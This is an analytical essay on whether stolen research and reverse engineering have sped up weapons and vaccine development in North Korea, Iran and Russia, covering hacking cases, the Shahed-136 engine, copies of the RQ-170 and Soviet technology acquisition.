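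However, the gap between the laboratory batch and the certificate is a poor measure of how long it takes to learn to make the vaccine. By late 2022 the world had plenty of COVID-19 vaccine and little reason to hurry another one into trials. Afrigen also had a larger job than making one vaccine, because it was building a plant and teaching 15 partners in other countries. Its work has since moved toward other diseases. CEPI's *South Africa’s Afrigen to develop human mRNA Rift Valley fever vaccine* describes one such project, and SAMRC's *Annual Report 2025-26* describes a tuberculosis vaccine whose first human trial was still being planned. The program's leaders now worry mainly about whether governments will buy the partners' vaccines, which will probably cost more than those from the big drug companies.

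Even so, Afrigen's experience suggests that documents make it easy to produce a small amount of an mRNA vaccine. Its skilled scientists, with suitable equipment, did this in only months and without stolen files. A state that claims success at this stage has shown that its scientists are competent, but it may still be years from a usable product.

### What stolen manufacturing records would have added

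Moderna's internal manufacturing records would probably have helped Afrigen more than Moderna's published patents did. Such records show which settings a company chose, which materials it rejected and how it recognized a bad batch, so Afrigen could have skipped some experiments. If difficulty with reliable production delayed the first clinical-grade batch, the records might have let Afrigen make it months earlier.

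Stolen records would have helped Afrigen less with its plant. Records from Moderna's factories describe Moderna's machines, and a manufacturer with different equipment has to adjust the process and then show its own regulator that the new version gives consistent results. Afrigen would still have needed money, trained operators and an inspector's approval of the building. If fitting out the plant took longer than perfecting the process, the records would not have brought the first trial doses forward.

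A secretive government could save time by telling its regulator to ask fewer questions, as Russia did when it approved Sputnik V before the large trial, but this would not improve the quality of the vaccine batches. Developers in North Korea would also have had to interpret Moderna's records without the American and Belgian specialists who advised Afrigen, and to import equipment under sanctions. Iran's institutes would have started with working factories and experienced staff, but their experience was in growing viruses and making proteins, so they would have had to learn mRNA production almost from the beginning.

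## Has stolen defense research sped up North Korea's weapons?

North Korea's arms makers have more people, factories and practice than its vaccine plants, so they are better placed to use stolen research. In 2022 the country had no tuberculosis vaccine, but it resumed testing missiles that could reach the United States. North Korean hackers have broken into a Russian missile designer, probably stolen from a South Korean shipyard, and attacked European drone makers. But no government appears to have published evidence that a weapon in North Korean service contains a stolen design, and North Korea was already working on weapons of the same kind before each attack.

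### What North Korea's hackers look for

In July 2024, American, South Korean and British agencies jointly warned about Andariel, a hacking group that belongs to North Korea's military intelligence service. *North Korea Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), the version published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, lists the subjects the group targeted, including tanks, torpedoes, submarines, fighter aircraft, drones, missiles, radar, satellites and uranium enrichment.

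The list also covers manufacturing by casting, machining, metal molding and 3D printing. Besides drawings, the hackers wanted contract specifications and bills of materials, which are lists of a product's parts. They seem to have known that a design alone is not enough to build a weapon. Some of the group's malware searched victims' files for defense-related words in English and Korean, so the hackers did not have to take everything.

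The agencies judged that one of Andariel's main jobs is to meet "collection requirements" for the nuclear and defense programs. If so, people in those programs ask for material, much as Carl Zeiss Jena placed orders with the Stasi, and the stolen files have a good chance of reaching engineers. But the agencies inferred this from Andariel's choice of targets. They published no order from a North Korean institute and did not link any stolen document to a weapon.

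North Korea also approaches engineers directly. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* (2025) reports that, according to South Korea's intelligence agency, North Korean operatives posed as recruiters on LinkedIn to question employees of South Korean defense firms. An engineer who describes his work to a fake recruiter may reveal some of the tacit knowledge missing from his company's files, if the recruiter knows enough to ask good follow-up questions.

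### Drones that look American

*North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes attacks on three makers of military equipment in central and southeastern Europe. Lazarus, the group that Kaspersky blamed for the vaccine break-ins, sent employees fake job offers with malware attached. The attacks began in March 2025 and targeted a metal engineering company, a maker of aircraft components and a defense company, according to SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Aim at European Drone Companies*.

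ESET wrote that the "suspected primary goal" was to steal proprietary information and manufacturing know-how, but did not say in its announcement whether the hackers got any. The evidence that they were interested in drones is circumstantial. The word "drone" appeared in the hackers' software, and one of the companies helps to make at least two models that Ukraine was using. North Korean soldiers were fighting for Russia in the Kursk region at the time, and ESET also suggested that their commanders may have wanted to know more about the weapons they were facing.

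According to ESET, North Korea has relied heavily on reverse engineering and theft to develop drones. ESET regards the Saetbyol-4 as a copy of the American RQ-4 Global Hawk reconnaissance drone and the Saetbyol-9 as a copy of the American MQ-9 Reaper attack drone, SecurityWeek reports. Neither can have come from the 2025 attacks, because North Korea displayed both in July 2023. *North Korean Strategic UAV Activity at Panghyon Airbase*, published by the American think tank CSIS, includes a satellite image of a Saetbyol-9 from September 2022, and ESET traced the main malware in the 2025 attacks back only to October 2022. Lazarus had other tools before then, so an earlier theft is possible, but ESET did not identify one.

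CSIS rejects the claim that the drones are clones of American aircraft. It estimates that the Saetbyol-4 is about 12 meters long, compared with 14.5 for the Global Hawk, and that the Saetbyol-9 is about 9 meters long, compared with 11 for the Reaper. If these unconfirmed figures are right, the builders did not simply follow American plans, though they may have shrunk the aircraft to suit a weaker engine. The Saetbyol-4 also resembles a Chinese drone, the WZ-7.

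CSIS thinks North Korea imitated the shapes of the two American aircraft to save time by starting from proven airframes. That would help, but it would not require espionage, since photographs of both aircraft are easy to find.

An aircraft's outline gives a rough idea of how its designers want it to fly, but not of how much fuel the engine burns, how sharp the camera is, or whether the operator can control the aircraft from beyond the horizon. The Global Hawk is valuable because its sensors can cover a large area and its data links can send the results to commanders far away. CSIS judges that the Saetbyols carry no comparable equipment, though it says this is also unconfirmed.

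People have misjudged a weapon's origin from its outline before. After North Korea paraded an attack drone in 2012, early public assessments called it a copy of the American MGM-107A. According to CSIS, the North Korean drone had a wingspan of about 5.3 meters, compared with about 3.0 meters for the American one, and the engine mountings were different.

North Korea has not finished its Saetbyol drones quickly either. According to CSIS's *North Korean UAVs at Panghyon*, both types still appeared to be prototypes or pre-production models in February 2026, almost three and a half years after the first satellite image. Janes, a defense publisher, noticed that two Saetbyol-9s at an air force anniversary display had different wings, which suggests that the design was still changing.

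The 2025 attacks may eventually provide clearer evidence. ESET says one target is part of the supply chain for advanced single-rotor drones (unmanned helicopters), which North Korea is also developing. If a North Korean helicopter drone had a European model's distinctive rotor head or gearbox, that would point to copying.

### The break-in at a Russian missile designer

Reuters' *Exclusive-North Korean hackers breached top Russian missile maker* (2023) reported that two North Korean groups, Lazarus and ScarCruft, broke into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a missile and satellite designer near Moscow. They were in its network from about late 2021 until May 2022.

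The evidence for the intrusion is unusually strong. While investigating it, a member of the company's IT staff accidentally uploaded internal emails to a portal that security researchers use. SentinelOne, an American security company, found the emails, and two independent experts checked their digital signatures against the hacked company's keys. The hackers could read email, move between networks and extract data. But Reuters could not determine whether they took any, so the first of the five questions, whether there was a theft, remains open.

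NPO Mashinostroyeniya designed the Zircon, a hypersonic cruise missile. Markus Schiller, who studies foreign aid to North Korea's missile program, said stolen information would not immediately let North Korea build one. "Getting plans won't help you much in building these things," he told Reuters, but he added that North Korea could still learn a lot from the company.

Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile researcher, thought the most useful thing to steal would be a manufacturing method. The company fuels and seals its SS-19 missiles, which are liquid-fuel intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), at the factory, so that soldiers don't have to fuel them at the launch site, where an enemy might spot them. This is difficult because the propellants, particularly the oxidizer, are very corrosive. North Korea had announced in late 2021 that it was doing the same thing. For a country that already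 builds liquid-fuel missiles, help with one such problem could be more useful than full plans for the Zircon.

The table compares the dates of the break-in with those of North Korea's own missile work. The 2021 plan and several of the later tests appear in *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). The MSMT is a group of 11 countries that tracks violations of United Nations sanctions on North Korea.

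| Date | Event | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First ICBM flights | Four years before the break-in |
| January 2021 | Kim Jong Un announces a plan for hypersonic missiles and solid-fuel ICBMs | Months before |
| September 2021 | First claimed hypersonic test, using factory-sealed fuel | Shortly before, or as it began |
| January 2022 | Two more claimed hypersonic tests | During |
| March 2022 | Full-range ICBM tests resume | During |
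| April 2023 | First flight of a solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18 | Eleven months after it ended |
| October 2024 | First flight of a larger solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-19 | More than two years after |

Kim had set these goals before the break-in, and North Korea had claimed a hypersonic flight and factory-sealed fuel by about the time the break-in began. Stolen files therefore cannot explain why the work started, but they could account for some of the later progress, since eleven months is long enough to correct a particular fault.

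However, the Russian company's specialties don't match North Korea's main achievements very well. Solid-fuel missiles like the Hwasong-18 carry no corrosive liquid, so their designers would have learned little from the SS-19's sealed tanks. The hypersonic weapons North Korea tested in 2021 and 2022 were launched on ballistic rockets, while the Zircon has an air-breathing engine. The most plausible benefit is the one Lewis named, but outsiders can't inspect North Korea's fuel tanks to check.

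### Submarine plans from a South Korean shipyard

The theft itself is easier to establish at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, which built submarines and warships for the South Korean navy. Bloomberg, citing a South Korean newspaper, reported that hackers took 40,000 documents in April 2016, about 60 of them classified. Jun (2017), in *North Korean Hackers Stole Submarine Secrets From Daewoo, Lawmaker Says*, reported that the classified documents included blueprints and technical data for submarines and for ships with Aegis, an American system that tracks and destroys many targets at once. Some of the classified documents concerned South Korea's technology for launching missiles from submarines.

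Most of this comes from an opposition lawmaker, Kyeong Dae-soo, though defense-industry sources corroborated the breach. Kyeong said military investigators had spent six months on the case before blaming North Korea, and he told Reuters, "we are almost 100 percent certain." South Korea's defense ministry declined to comment.

North Korea was already testing a submarine-launched missile before the April 2016 theft. It had announced its first underwater launch in May 2015. In August 2016, one of its submarines fired a missile that flew about 500 kilometers. Four months would have been very little time to sort the stolen documents and redesign a missile that was already flying. South Korea, the country the hackers stole from, was better at building submarines but behind North Korea in testing missiles launched from them. It did not launch a ballistic missile from a submarine until September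 2021.

Daewoo's documents might therefore have helped more with the submarine than with its missile. In September 2023, more than seven years after the theft, North Korea launched the *Hero Kim Kun Ok*, a missile submarine adapted from a 1950s Soviet design. North Korean yards had been building the original type since the 1970s. Engineers who had Daewoo's plans and could use them would presumably have preferred a more modern hull. The plans may still have influenced parts that outsiders can't see, such as equipment for making the submarine quieter.

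The stolen files on Aegis ships might have helped North Korea build the *Choe Hyon*, a 5,000-ton destroyer launched in April 2025. It has flat radar panels on its superstructure, as Aegis ships do, but many navies now mount radars this way, and nine years had passed since the theft. A month later, a second destroyer of the same type capsized during its launch. State media blamed inexperienced command and carelessness, which better drawings would not have fixed.

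Hackers later breached Daewoo again. According to The Record's *North Korean hackers breach South Korean submarine builder again*, government sources said the stolen files included plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. South Korea's arms procurement agency confirmed the breach but said it was still investigating who was responsible. North Korea announced plans for a nuclear submarine in January 2021, and in March 2025 its state media showed one under construction. The hardest part of building one is probably making a reactor that fits inside it. Daewoo's files are unlikely to have explained how to do that, because South Korea had never built a nuclear submarine.

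North Korea may have wanted the documents to learn how to evade South Korea's Aegis ships and submarines rather than to copy them. Bloomberg explained that these vessels were central to South Korea's plans for a pre-emptive strike if the North sent out a submarine with ballistic missiles. If North Korean crews knew how the vessels search, they could try to avoid them. Jun mentions another suspected North Korean hack, in September 2016, that took a joint American and South Korean war plan, which would help commanders but not weapons engineers.

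### Foreign teachers and domestic practice

North Korea's missile industry is much older than its hacking groups. Around 1980 the country got a few Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt, and in 1984 it tested its own version. Experts dispute how much of that work the North Koreans did without Soviet help. In 1992 Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to Pyongyang.

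The origin of North Korea's missile engines is also disputed. In 2017 the missile analyst Michael Elleman argued that the engine in its new long-range missiles had come through illicit networks from Ukraine or Russia. Ukraine denied supplying it, and American officials thought North Korea could build such engines itself. A real engine would have helped North Korea much more than a stolen drawing, because engineers can take an engine apart, measure it and run it on a test stand. If Elleman was wrong, North Korea's engineers could already build the engine without help in 2017. Either way, the largest advance in North Korea's long-range missiles came before the break-in at NPO Mashinostroyeniya.

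Flight tests have given those engineers a lot of practice. According to MSMT, North Korea fired more than 120 ballistic missiles between 2006 and 2017, and about 150 more between 2019 and April 2025. Even a missile that breaks up in flight can help its designers if their instruments record what failed. The drone program also has a long history. CSIS dates North Korea's interest in drones to the 1970s, when American drones were flying along its coasts. North Korea bought small drones from China, copied them, and reportedly tested its first domestic design in 1997.

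North Korea can also produce weapons in quantity. One MSMT member country says North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles and as many as 9 million artillery shells and rockets in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group using public information, estimated only 4.2 to 5.8 million munitions over the longer period from August 2023 to March 2025. Supplying even the lower number would require very large stocks or factories.

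Missile debris shows that North Korea was sending newly made weapons as well as old stock. In August 2024, Conflict Armament Research, a British organization that examines weapons recovered from battlefields, documented the remains of four North Korean missiles in Ukraine. One had parts marked with the number 113, which probably stands for 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, North Korea made the missile and Russia fired it within about eight months.

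The same organization found that the missiles contained recently made foreign components. North Korea's arms factories evidently depend on smuggled parts for at least some of their output, so a stolen design would be of little use to them if it required a component they could not smuggle.

### Russian help since 2023

In September 2023 North Korea began supplying Russia with weapons for its war against Ukraine, and has received military help in return. The United Nations no longer has its own investigators looking into this, because the mandate of its panel of experts on North Korea ran out on April 30, 2024, after Russia vetoed an extension, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The panel had begun investigating the arms shipments, and that April three of its experts went to Ukraine and identified a missile that had hit Kharkiv as North Korean.

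The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up MSMT in October 2024 to carry on the work. MSMT attributes many of its findings to a single unnamed member country and publishes little of the underlying evidence, so outsiders can check only some of them.

MSMT says that Russia has given North Korea at least one Pantsir air-defense vehicle and jamming equipment, along with knowledge of how to operate them. It also says that Russian feedback on the performance of North Korea's ballistic missiles improved their guidance. Reuters reported in February 2025, in an article MSMT cites, that the missiles fired in Ukraine had become markedly more accurate. Engineers can learn from such feedback what is wrong with their own missile, which they cannot learn from another country's design files.

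There is also some evidence of Russian help with drones. CSIS cites a March 2025 assessment by South Korea's National Intelligence Service that North Korean troops in Russia were learning modern drone tactics. SecurityWeek mentions reports that Russia is helping North Korea produce its own version of the Shahed, a cheap Iranian attack drone. Making a Shahed requires much less industrial capacity than making a Global Hawk. Open instruction from Russia may therefore help North Korea's drone force more than anything Lazarus found in Europe.

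Russian help makes it harder to measure what theft contributes. If North Korea fields a better missile tomorrow, its engineers may have learned from Russian advisers, combat reports, stolen files or their own tests, and the timing alone would not show which. The break-in at NPO Mashinostroyeniya is easier to interpret because it ended more than a year before the arms shipments began. North Korea evidently wanted something in 2021 that Russia had not given it. Its attacks on European companies in 2025 suggest that Russian help still did not meet all its needs.

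### Why missile engineers may absorb more than a poor economy suggests

The benefit of stolen research varied by industry in East Germany, and North Korea's missile industry is much closer to the technological frontier than its drug industry. The government can give missile builders the best graduates, scarce machine tools and foreign currency, even if the rest of the country has to go without them.

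Experienced engineers also know what they are missing. A team whose fuel tanks keep corroding can ask for files on that problem, recognize a useful answer, try it on an existing production line and find out from its next test whether it worked. The team then spends little time checking stolen material, and the answer is more likely to speed up the missile because the fault is what is delaying it. North Korea's vaccine developers had no comparable production line for trying stolen improvements.

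Such a team might have solved the problem soon anyway, so the stolen research may have saved it little time. Its skill is also specific to one field. Long practice with rocket motors helps little in building a reconnaissance drone's sensors or a submarine's reactor, and Gilli and Gilli's argument about the difficulty of copying still applies to weapons that advanced. North Korea got its best results from stolen designs in uranium centrifuges, where it also had sample machines and decades of nuclear training.

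North Korean hackers may be helping the country's weapons programs more by stealing money than by stealing research. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that they stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. North Korean officials have used cryptocurrency in deals for military equipment and copper, a raw material for munitions. A missile factory can use stolen money to buy foreign parts and materials it cannot make, without its staff having to understand stolen research.

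## Has stolen research sped up Iranian or Russian weapons?

Iran's best-known weapon, the Shahed-136 attack drone, uses a copy of a small German engine that Iran bought through front companies. Iran also captured an American stealth drone and built aircraft that resemble it but seem to lack most of what made it valuable. American prosecutors say that Iranian hackers stole software for designing artillery shells, but no weapon has been publicly linked to it.

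The most detailed evidence on Russia is forty years old. Soviet weapons designers gained a great deal from Western technology, but the American government concluded in 1985 that new Soviet weapons still took about as long to reach the troops as before. The effect of theft on Russian weapons since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine is much harder to judge.

### Software from Vermont

PRODAS is a program for designing projectiles, from bullets to satellite-guided artillery shells, and analyzing how they fly. Its maker, the Vermont company Arrow Tech, typically charged between $40,000 and $800,000 for it, depending on customization and support. Foreign buyers needed an American export license, and the program required a hardware key to run.

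The U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont's *Superseding Indictment* (2016) alleges that Iranian hacker Mohammed Reza Rezakhah broke into Arrow Tech's computers on October 22, 2012, and copied a version of PRODAS that was about four months old. Prosecutors allege that businessman Mohammed Saeed Ajily told him and others which programs to steal or unlock, then sold the programs in Iran. A third man pleaded guilty to related conduct, and the United States later returned him to Iran in a prisoner swap, Voice of America reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company* notes that the charges against Rezakhah and Ajily are only accusations.

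Ajily was advertising PRODAS in January 2012, nine months before the break-in. He may have had an older copy or been selling something he hoped to get. If he had an older copy, the theft gave his customers an update rather than a new ability.

The group boasted of getting software for Iranian institutions, including Malek Ashtar Defense University, Sharif Technical University and Shiraz Electro Optic Industry. But that list covered customers for all kinds of software, and the indictment names no buyer of PRODAS. Several government and military bodies gave Ajily certificates of appreciation, so they were evidently satisfied with something he had sold them.

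A customer who pays for a particular program probably has a use for it, so this trade is more likely to help weapons development than files a hacker took at random. The software also performs calculations that an expert would otherwise have to do. But the user still has to enter accurate data about the shell and notice when a result makes no sense, without the support that Arrow Tech's legitimate customers could buy. A factory then has to make the shell, and soldiers have to test-fire it.

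Engineers could use PRODAS to discard bad designs before building them, and the finished shell would show no trace of the software. The lack of a weapon known to have been designed with it is therefore weak evidence that the software was useless. But without such a weapon, nobody outside Iran can estimate how much time, if any, the theft saved.

### The captured stealth drone

In early December 2011 an RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone, came down in Iran largely intact. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had deceived it with false satellite navigation signals, though it may have malfunctioned. Either way, Iran had the aircraft itself to take apart, rather than only stolen files.

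In *Can Iran Replicate U.S. Drones?*, Wynne asked two American specialists in 2012 what Iran could do with the U.S. drone. Michael Elleman compared the task to working out a recipe from a piece of cake. He said Iran could copy the drone's shape and perhaps identify the ingredients of its radar-absorbing coating, but could not work out how the coating was made. John Pike thought Iran could reproduce the airframe in months but would probably never reproduce the rest.

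Iran displayed a full-size copy of the US RQ-170 stealth drone, the Shahed-171 Simorgh, in May 2014. It announced a test flight that November, but some analysts suspected that the landing footage showed a smaller model, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iranians fly knock-off of US stealth drone*. Several scaled-down versions followed. An Iranian defense analyst cited in The Aviationist's *Iran's RQ-170 Clone Destroyed in US Strikes* (2026) said they were 40 and 60 percent of the original's size.

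Iranian state television later showed a hangar full of the smaller aircraft, and The War Zone's *Iran Unveils Fleet of Combat Drones, Claims They’re Copies of Captured RQ-170* describes the footage. The drones had propellers, which make them easier for radar to detect, and no visible sensors or landing gear. One seemed to have a jet intake, but there was nothing behind it. According to Janes' *Iran unveils new version of armed stealth UAV*, one version carried four missiles under its body, which would have made it even more visible to radar, and had no apparent system for aiming them.

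Iran kept working on the design. A video from November 2023 shows jet and propeller versions, with technicians lifting airframes out of molds and fitting control surfaces to a row of them. Iran had evidently learned to manufacture the shape in numbers. Whether it ever matched the coating, the satellite data links or the sensors is unknown and can't be determined from its footage or the photographs.

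On February 10, 2018, an Israeli helicopter shot down a drone that had taken off in Syria and crossed into Israel, and Israel recovered the wreckage. Brigadier General Tomer Bar, the Israeli Air Force's chief of staff, told Defense News (2018) that the Iranians had "more or less duplicated" the RQ-170. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone specialist, was less impressed because the video showed no trail of hot air from a jet engine, and he thought the interception showed that Iran had to improve its stealth. But Israel said it had tracked the drone since takeoff, perhaps with help from other intelligence, so the interception was not a fair test of how well radar could detect it.

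Elleman also said Iran could learn from the wreck without copying it. Iran could test the coating against its own radars to learn which frequencies detected it best, or study the cameras to learn what to hide from them. No public evidence shows whether Iran did either successfully.

### The engine of the Shahed-136

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone that flies to its target and explodes. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* traces it to the Harpy, an Israeli drone that homes in on radar stations. Iran copied the Harpy and added satellite navigation to produce the Shahed-131, then enlarged the frame and fitted a stronger engine to produce the 136. The Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Who Copied Who?* places the 136 in a separate family from the RQ-170, which people often assume is its ancestor.

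That engine is based on the Limbach L550E, which a small German company designed in the 1980s for motor gliders. According to the Wisconsin Project's *The Cat's Out of the Bag*, Iran probably bought as many as 34 L550Es in 2005 and 2006, through front companies in the Netherlands and Taiwan that falsified export documents. By March 2011 an Iranian company called Mado was advertising its own version, the MD550. In June 2013 rebels in Syria shot down an Iranian reconnaissance drone that seemed to have one inside.

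Investigators have confirmed the link by taking apart the drones Russia fires at Ukraine. Conflict Armament Research, which also examined the North Korean missiles, studied parts from 20 Iranian-made drones and munitions, about half of them Shahed-136s. The Egypt Independent reported that the group confirmed Mado had reverse-engineered the motor. According to CNN, Iran had illicitly acquired the German technology almost 20 years earlier. The public evidence therefore covers acquisition, copying and use in combat, far more than it does for PRODAS.

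Even so, Iran was slow to mass-produce a weapon that used the engine. It displayed a drone resembling the Shahed-136 in December 2014, then showed nothing more of it until 2019. The Wisconsin Project suggests that engines or other parts may have been scarce. Each flight of a one-way drone destroys an engine, whereas a few engines can keep a small fleet of reusable drones flying for years.

Chinese suppliers may have eased the shortage. A Chinese-owned group took over the Limbach business in stages between 2011 and 2017 and set up production in Xiamen, China. Separately, a Hong Kong company run by a business partner of Mado's founder paid more than $450,000 for aluminum castings and spark plug caps, both engine parts. The Wisconsin Project concedes that none of this proves the Limbach companies sold anything to Iran. The evidence does suggest that Mado still relied on foreign parts long after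 it had copied the design.

The drone's navigation and sensors also need imported electronics. Many are ordinary commercial parts, and Iran has people who can build military equipment from them. The U.S. Department of Justice charged the head of SDRA, a Tehran company that sold navigation systems with significant military applications. The department describes him as an engineer with a doctorate from Sharif University and postdoctoral training in Lausanne.

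### Why the simple drone suited Iran

The table compares how long each acquisition took to appear in the field. It uses the date of the first well-documented public sighting, so the real intervals may be shorter.

| What Iran obtained | When | First known use in the field | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRODAS software | October 2012, perhaps earlier | None publicly known | Unknown |
| RQ-170 drone | December 2011 | A copy flown into Israel, February 2018 | About 6 years |
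| Limbach engines | 2005–06 | A copy in a reconnaissance drone, June 2013 | 7 to 8 years |
| Limbach engines | 2005–06 | The Shahed-136, by 2021 | About 15 years |

Iran fielded an aircraft based on the captured RQ-170 slightly sooner than one based on the bought engine, and much sooner than the Shahed-136. But it did so by leaving out the difficult parts, such as stealth, good sensors and a satellite link. Apart from its shape, the result was an ordinary drone, which Iran already had. The engine took longer to become important, but Iran could copy everything that mattered about it, and has since fired thousands of drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases in the Gulf.

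A one-way drone can be built to low standards. American military intelligence estimates the Shahed-136's range at 2,500 kilometers, which would take about 14 hours to fly at roughly 180 kilometers per hour. An engine that lasts 20 hours is therefore good enough, though it would be unacceptable in a piloted glider. The drone needs no landing gear, and if it follows a preset route to a fixed target, it needs no data link to a pilot. CSIS puts the cost at $20,000 to $50,000 per drone, so Iran can also afford to lose most of them.

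Iran also had relevant experience with drones. During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, universities, military institutions and volunteers built radio-controlled aircraft with cameras. Engineers from that tradition already understood small airframes and engines, so a foreign motor gave them a part they lacked for work they knew how to do. Iran had little comparable experience with centrifuges when it bought designs for them.

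If Iran had never bought a Limbach engine, it could probably have adapted a similar one, with some delay. Many companies make small piston engines, and the Shahed-131 uses a copy of a British one. The Shahed-136 itself is also easy to copy. The United States reverse-engineered it to make its own cheap attack drone, LUCAS, and used it against Iran in 2026.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet government ran technology theft as part of its planning system. Weapons designers in 12 industries sent in requests, which the Military Industrial Commission (known by its Russian initials, VPK) turned into numbered orders, funded and passed to the intelligence services and other collectors. This account comes from the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), which drew on information obtained directly by the United States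 and its allies. The report is unsigned but is probably the CIA's work. Robert Gates, then the agency's head of analysis, hinted at this in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, where he told the recipient that the style might look familiar.

Each year the collectors satisfied about a third of the orders and brought home roughly 100,000 documents, about 90 percent of them unclassified, and several thousand pieces of hardware. Soviet military projects used about 20 percent of the documents and half of the hardware. The Soviets judged only 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied orders to be among the most significant for military research, a pattern much like the Stasi's.

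Western technology helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s, but in different ways. According to figures from Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, reported in the Los Angeles Times (1985), it raised the technical level of 66 percent of the projects without being credited with shortening them. It eliminated or significantly shortened research stages in 27 percent. Another 5 percent were new projects, and 2 percent changed direction.

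Soviet officials estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter had saved them about five years in developing radars for finding and attacking low-flying aircraft from above. The documents described signal-processing methods and component designs, and Soviet engineers built several of these into their own radars. The Soviet Union had an established radar industry, so the gain fits the East German pattern.

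Yet the same American report concludes that "the basic time for fielding" advanced Soviet weapons stayed about the same. That is hard to reconcile with Weinberger's claim that the Soviets were "advancing their military programs by several years", unless he meant the quality of the weapons. Designers could have spent the time saved by stolen research on a more ambitious weapon. The Soviet Union would then have got a better weapon on the usual date, and without theft it would have had to wait longer for one as good. Or a new radar may have been ready early and waited for the aircraft, in which case the theft would not have helped field any weapon sooner.

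The savings figures also come from Soviet managers, who had reason to exaggerate them to make their programs look successful. The American report acknowledges this but describes the figures as conservative because they leave out capital costs. The report was meant to win support for tighter security and export controls, so its sponsors had reason to stress how much the Soviets had gained.

### The decision to copy IBM

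IBM announced the System/360, a family of compatible mainframe computers, in 1964. At the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies chose to build their own family compatible with it, called Ryad, instead of developing one of the Soviet designs. The first models appeared in the early 1970s. The Radio Industry ministry kept asking for more IBM material, including documents on three models of the System/370, IBM's next family, and on its operating system.

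The case for copying rests largely on software. A computer that follows IBM's architecture can run programs written for IBM's machines, so Soviet users could adapt years of other people's programming. A common standard also let factories in different countries make machines and disk drives that worked together. The alternative was several incompatible Soviet designs, each needing its own programs. In a 1983 estimate, released in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, American intelligence agencies regarded Western technology as a major factor in Soviet progress in computers and microelectronics since the early 1970s.

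The case against copying computers is that the copier stays behind with each new model. Every copy is late by the time it takes to obtain the original and its documents, plus the time it takes to reproduce it. Better spies can shorten the first delay, but the second depends on the copier's engineers and factories, and it grows as computers become more complex. The copier's designers also get less practice in deciding what a new computer should be. Some leading Soviet designers, including Sergei Lebedev, opposed the decision to copy.

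The same difficulty was worse with chips. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept most of its part number. The 1985 report predicted that copying would soon get much harder, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and also master the steps for making the chip. It predicted that the Soviet lag in microelectronics would widen as a result.

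Even if the critics are right that copying preserved the lag, the decision was not necessarily a mistake, because a steady lag is better than a growing one. Nobody knows whether Soviet designers would have kept up on their own. Lebedev's earlier machines were good enough to suggest that they might have, but the designers worked under the same poor incentives and excessive secrecy that the American report blamed for the country's dependence on Western ideas. Copying probably gave ordinary Soviet users better computers in the 1970s but left the industry less able to produce original ones afterward.

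### Russia since 2022

The Soviet Union ran separate programs to steal designs and to smuggle equipment. The VPK program mainly sought documents and single samples to learn from. A second program, under the trade ministry and the intelligence services, diverted production equipment in quantity. Through the two programs, the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 pieces of Western equipment for making microelectronics. Engineers need such equipment to make use of a stolen chip design, but not to use a smuggled chip, which they can solder straight into a device.

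Russia's war against Ukraine has exposed its dependence on imported goods. By 2023 Western governments had drawn up overlapping lists of common goods that Russia and Iran wanted for weapons, including chips, machine tools, ball bearings and aircraft engines. Russia's need for foreign chips is consistent with the prediction made four decades earlier, in 1985, but the collapse of Russian industry in the 1990s would also explain much of that need.

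Russia's clearest gain from foreign weapons technology since 2022 came from the Shahed-136 drone, which it bought from Iran. Iran began sending the drones in the fall of 2022 and helped Russia set up a factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan. According to planning documents from the plant, analyzed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Highlights of Institute Assessment of Alabuga Drone Documents*, Iran also delivered up to 600 drones for workers there to assemble. By mid-2023 the plant was mass-producing the drone under the name Geran-2. Russia reached that point in less than a year because it had Iran's help and an existing arms industry.

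Even then, Russia relied on foreign suppliers. Frontelligence's *Shaheds, Dollars, and Beijing* cites a Ukrainian officer who reported in 2023 that Russian-built drones had begun to use engines from the Chinese company Beijing MicroPilot. Another Russian manufacturer bought engines from Limbach's Xiamen branch for a related drone, the Garpiya. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Shahed Engines Fail Mid-Flight Unlike Iranian Originals* quotes a Ukrainian foundation's claim that a Russian-built MD550 engine lasts only four or five hours, or 720 to 900 kilometers at the Shahed's usual speed, while an Iranian one lasts more than 20 hours. Ukrainians have an interest in disparaging Russian engines, so the claim needs independent testing. If it is right, Russia did not match Iran's quality in a simple engine even when it was authorized to produce it.

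Russian companies also buy foreign products to copy them. In *How US Engines Ended Up Powering Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones*, Litnarovych describes an investigation by The Insider into Angar-22, a sanctioned Russian company. It imported small Swiwin turbojets, which hobbyists use in model aircraft, for "disassembly and study," according to customs records. This is reverse engineering from a purchased sample, much like Iran's copying of the Limbach. It evades sanctions but involves no stolen research.

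In 2018 the Associated Press found that Fancy Bear, a hacking group tied to Russian intelligence, had targeted people at the defense companies Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Boeing, Airbus and General Atomics (Center for the Study of the Drone, *Weekly Roundup 2/12/18*, 2018). Those attacks came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the list of targets does not show what the hackers took.

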